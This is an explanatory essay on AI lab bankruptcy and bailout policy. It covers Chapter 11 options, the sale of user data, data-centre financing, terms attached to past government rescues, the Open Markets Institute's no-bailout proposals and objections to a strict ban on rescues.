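Selling a bankrupt AI lab's records of users' conversations would raise privacy problems. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an independent official to review the sale of customers' data and held that state privacy laws still applied. An AI lab's buyer would probably face similar limits.

**Customers and staff.** Customers with a licence to run the model themselves may be able to keep using it even if the lab drops the contract. Baker Donelson notes that most customers only pay for access, which may not give them the same protection. These customers can switch to a rival, and so can the staff, whose shares in the lab are probably worthless. The lab can offer engineers bonuses to stay, but the law makes it very difficult to pay such bonuses to senior executives.

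The creditors then either swap the debt they are owed for shares and take over the company, or approve a sale. A court can usually transfer the assets free of the old debts, so a new owner could run the same service at a lower cost.

The remaining shortfall of 10 is the most likely reason for Chapter 11 to fail. The lab could close it by cutting its training budget from 25 to 15, but its models would then fall behind and customers would leave. WorldCom did not face this problem because its network kept working without new research. A lab may therefore have to find a buyer within a few months. If the whole industry were in trouble, the only bidders might be hyperscalers, and competition authorities might object to their buying the lab.

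Few cases have tested any of this. The parent of Builder.ai, a software company accused of exaggerating its use of AI, went straight to liquidation in 2025. Character.AI, which makes chatbots for entertainment, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs and potential legal liabilities and hoped to arrange "value-maximizing transactions". Its founders had already moved to Google in 2024, so the case is a useful test of what an AI company is worth without its founders. The company is too small for the case to show how an OpenAI bankruptcy would affect lenders.

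Data centres should be easier to keep open. Quinn Emanuel describes how lenders had a court appoint a manager to run an office property after its owner defaulted on a $149 million mortgage, and expects lenders to do the same with data centres. The greater legal danger is a dispute over who owns the equipment. If a court decided that a special purpose vehicle had made a loan instead of buying the chips, the vehicle's lenders could have to wait for repayment alongside the lab's other creditors.

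### Conditions on public money

If a bankruptcy would fail only because the company lacks cash, a government could lend the money and insist on being repaid first. Suppose a company owes 100 and its assets would sell for 50 if it closed, but a new loan of 20 would keep it running and make it worth 90. If the government makes that loan and is repaid last, existing lenders take all 90 and taxpayers get nothing. If the government is repaid first, it recovers its 20 and the existing lenders get 70, still 20 more than if the company had closed.

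Shares or warrants give taxpayers some of the gain when a rescue works, to offset the losses when one fails. Limits on pay, dividends and buybacks stop public money from going straight to managers and owners. The results of four earlier programmes depended heavily on such terms.

| Programme | Public money | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, 2008 | $29 billion loan | JPMorgan bore the first $1 billion or so of losses | Repaid with a small profit |
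| Banks, from 2008 | $245 billion | Shares paying at least 5% a year in most cases, plus warrants | About $275 billion received |
| AIG, from 2008 | Up to $182 billion | Government took about 80% of the company, and later more | About $23 billion profit |
| Airlines, 2020–21 | About $60 billion in payroll support | Mostly grants; some loans and warrants; limits on pay and buybacks | Warrants sold for $557 million |

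Taxpayers can profit from a rescue and still get less than a fair price. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* calculates that the Bear Stearns assets returned about 1% a year, less than inflation. In September 2008, Warren Buffett invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs at 10% a year, with warrants to buy another $5 billion of shares. A month later, the government invested $10 billion at 5%, with warrants for only $1.5 billion. The government also let AIG pay some of its trading partners in full, so they took no loss on contracts that AIG could not have honoured alone.

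Strict bailout terms can discourage firms from seeking help until it is too late, and can also encourage early repayment. Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu found that banks with highly paid chief executives were more likely to leave the government's programme early, when its pay limits were tightening.

### The Open Markets proposals

The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against corporate monopolies, published its report on May 13, 2026. The author, Matthew Scherer, opposes any AI bailout and proposes to:

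- send failing AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy, and stop the largest technology companies from buying them cheaply
- spend public money on workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and electricity customers instead
- end circular deals that inflate earnings, close the loopholes that hide debt in separate companies, and make large private firms publish accounts like listed ones
- regulate cloud computing as a public utility, under separate ownership from AI
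- break up the most important financial firms or require much stronger finances, with a faster way to handle those that fail

Scherer mentions "speed bankruptcy" as one way to limit the need for rescue. If a bank has assets of 90 and owes 60 to depositors and 40 to bondholders, the bondholders would immediately become its owners. They would hold shares worth 30 in place of the 40 they were owed, and the bank could open the next morning.

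Scherer's central argument is that contagion can be stopped without saving the first firm to fail, because AI companies do not hold people's deposits and a court can safely freeze their debts. This is persuasive for the labs. By November 2026, however, AI agents were completing 41% of the freelance projects in one test and Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted basis, which weakens Scherer's claims that generative AI breaks down on even moderately complex tasks and has no clear path to profit. The case for bankruptcy doesn't depend on those claims, because a failed company's service is easier to sell if it is useful.

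Keeping the largest companies out of bankruptcy sales could also be costly. If a hyperscaler would pay 40 for a failed provider's chips and the next bidder would pay 25, excluding the hyperscaler costs creditors 15 and lowers the price of everyone else's chips. Officials could instead let hyperscalers buy chips but bar them from buying rival labs, which matter more for competition.

### Objections to a strict no-rescue rule

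On October 28, 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution against AI rescues (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Even a binding law would face the commitment problem, since Congress could repeal it in a crisis.

Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that after the post-2008 reforms, investors thought the government was much less likely to rescue the largest American banks, and charged those banks more to borrow. The reforms included higher capital and a procedure for closing a large bank, which made it less frightening to refuse a rescue. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argued in an interview with Hendrix (2026) that lawmakers should prepare for a crash now instead of writing hasty laws during one. Public anger may also discourage rescues. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout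 Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, think the 2008 rescues hurt the Obama administration because it seemed to protect bankers and leave ordinary people to cope alone.

An overly broad ban on rescues could deepen a slump. Casar (2026) submitted text opposing special help for "financial firms with exposure" to AI, including emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. Read literally, that could deny help to a sound insurer that needed cash for a month. If banks had to absorb the AI losses without raising capital, lending could shrink by several times the original loss. A better rule would bar aid to insolvent AI companies and their owners but allow secured loans to solvent lenders.

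Scherer's plan to help households would support spending, but it would not restore credit to sound businesses whose lenders had failed. Protecting jobs at AI companies is a weaker reason for a rescue than restoring credit. The Open Markets Institute notes that Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008. Many more people build data centres or make equipment for them, but a rescue would save those jobs only by paying for more construction.

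Supporters of a rescue could also argue that the country needs its AI labs for defence. Scherer replies that language models are too unreliable for life-or-death decisions and that the government could fund military research directly. The point about reliability is unlikely to persuade the Pentagon, which already uses these models. But the government could pay to keep a particular service running during bankruptcy and could block a foreign buyer. It did not need to save Global Crossing's owners to protect the company's cables.

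Model weights are harder to protect than physical assets because a thief can copy them without taking anything away. A bankrupt lab might lose security staff just when foreign governments were most interested in its models. A court could let the lab borrow to keep those staff. If the government paid to keep them instead, it would spend far less than it would on repaying the lab's creditors.
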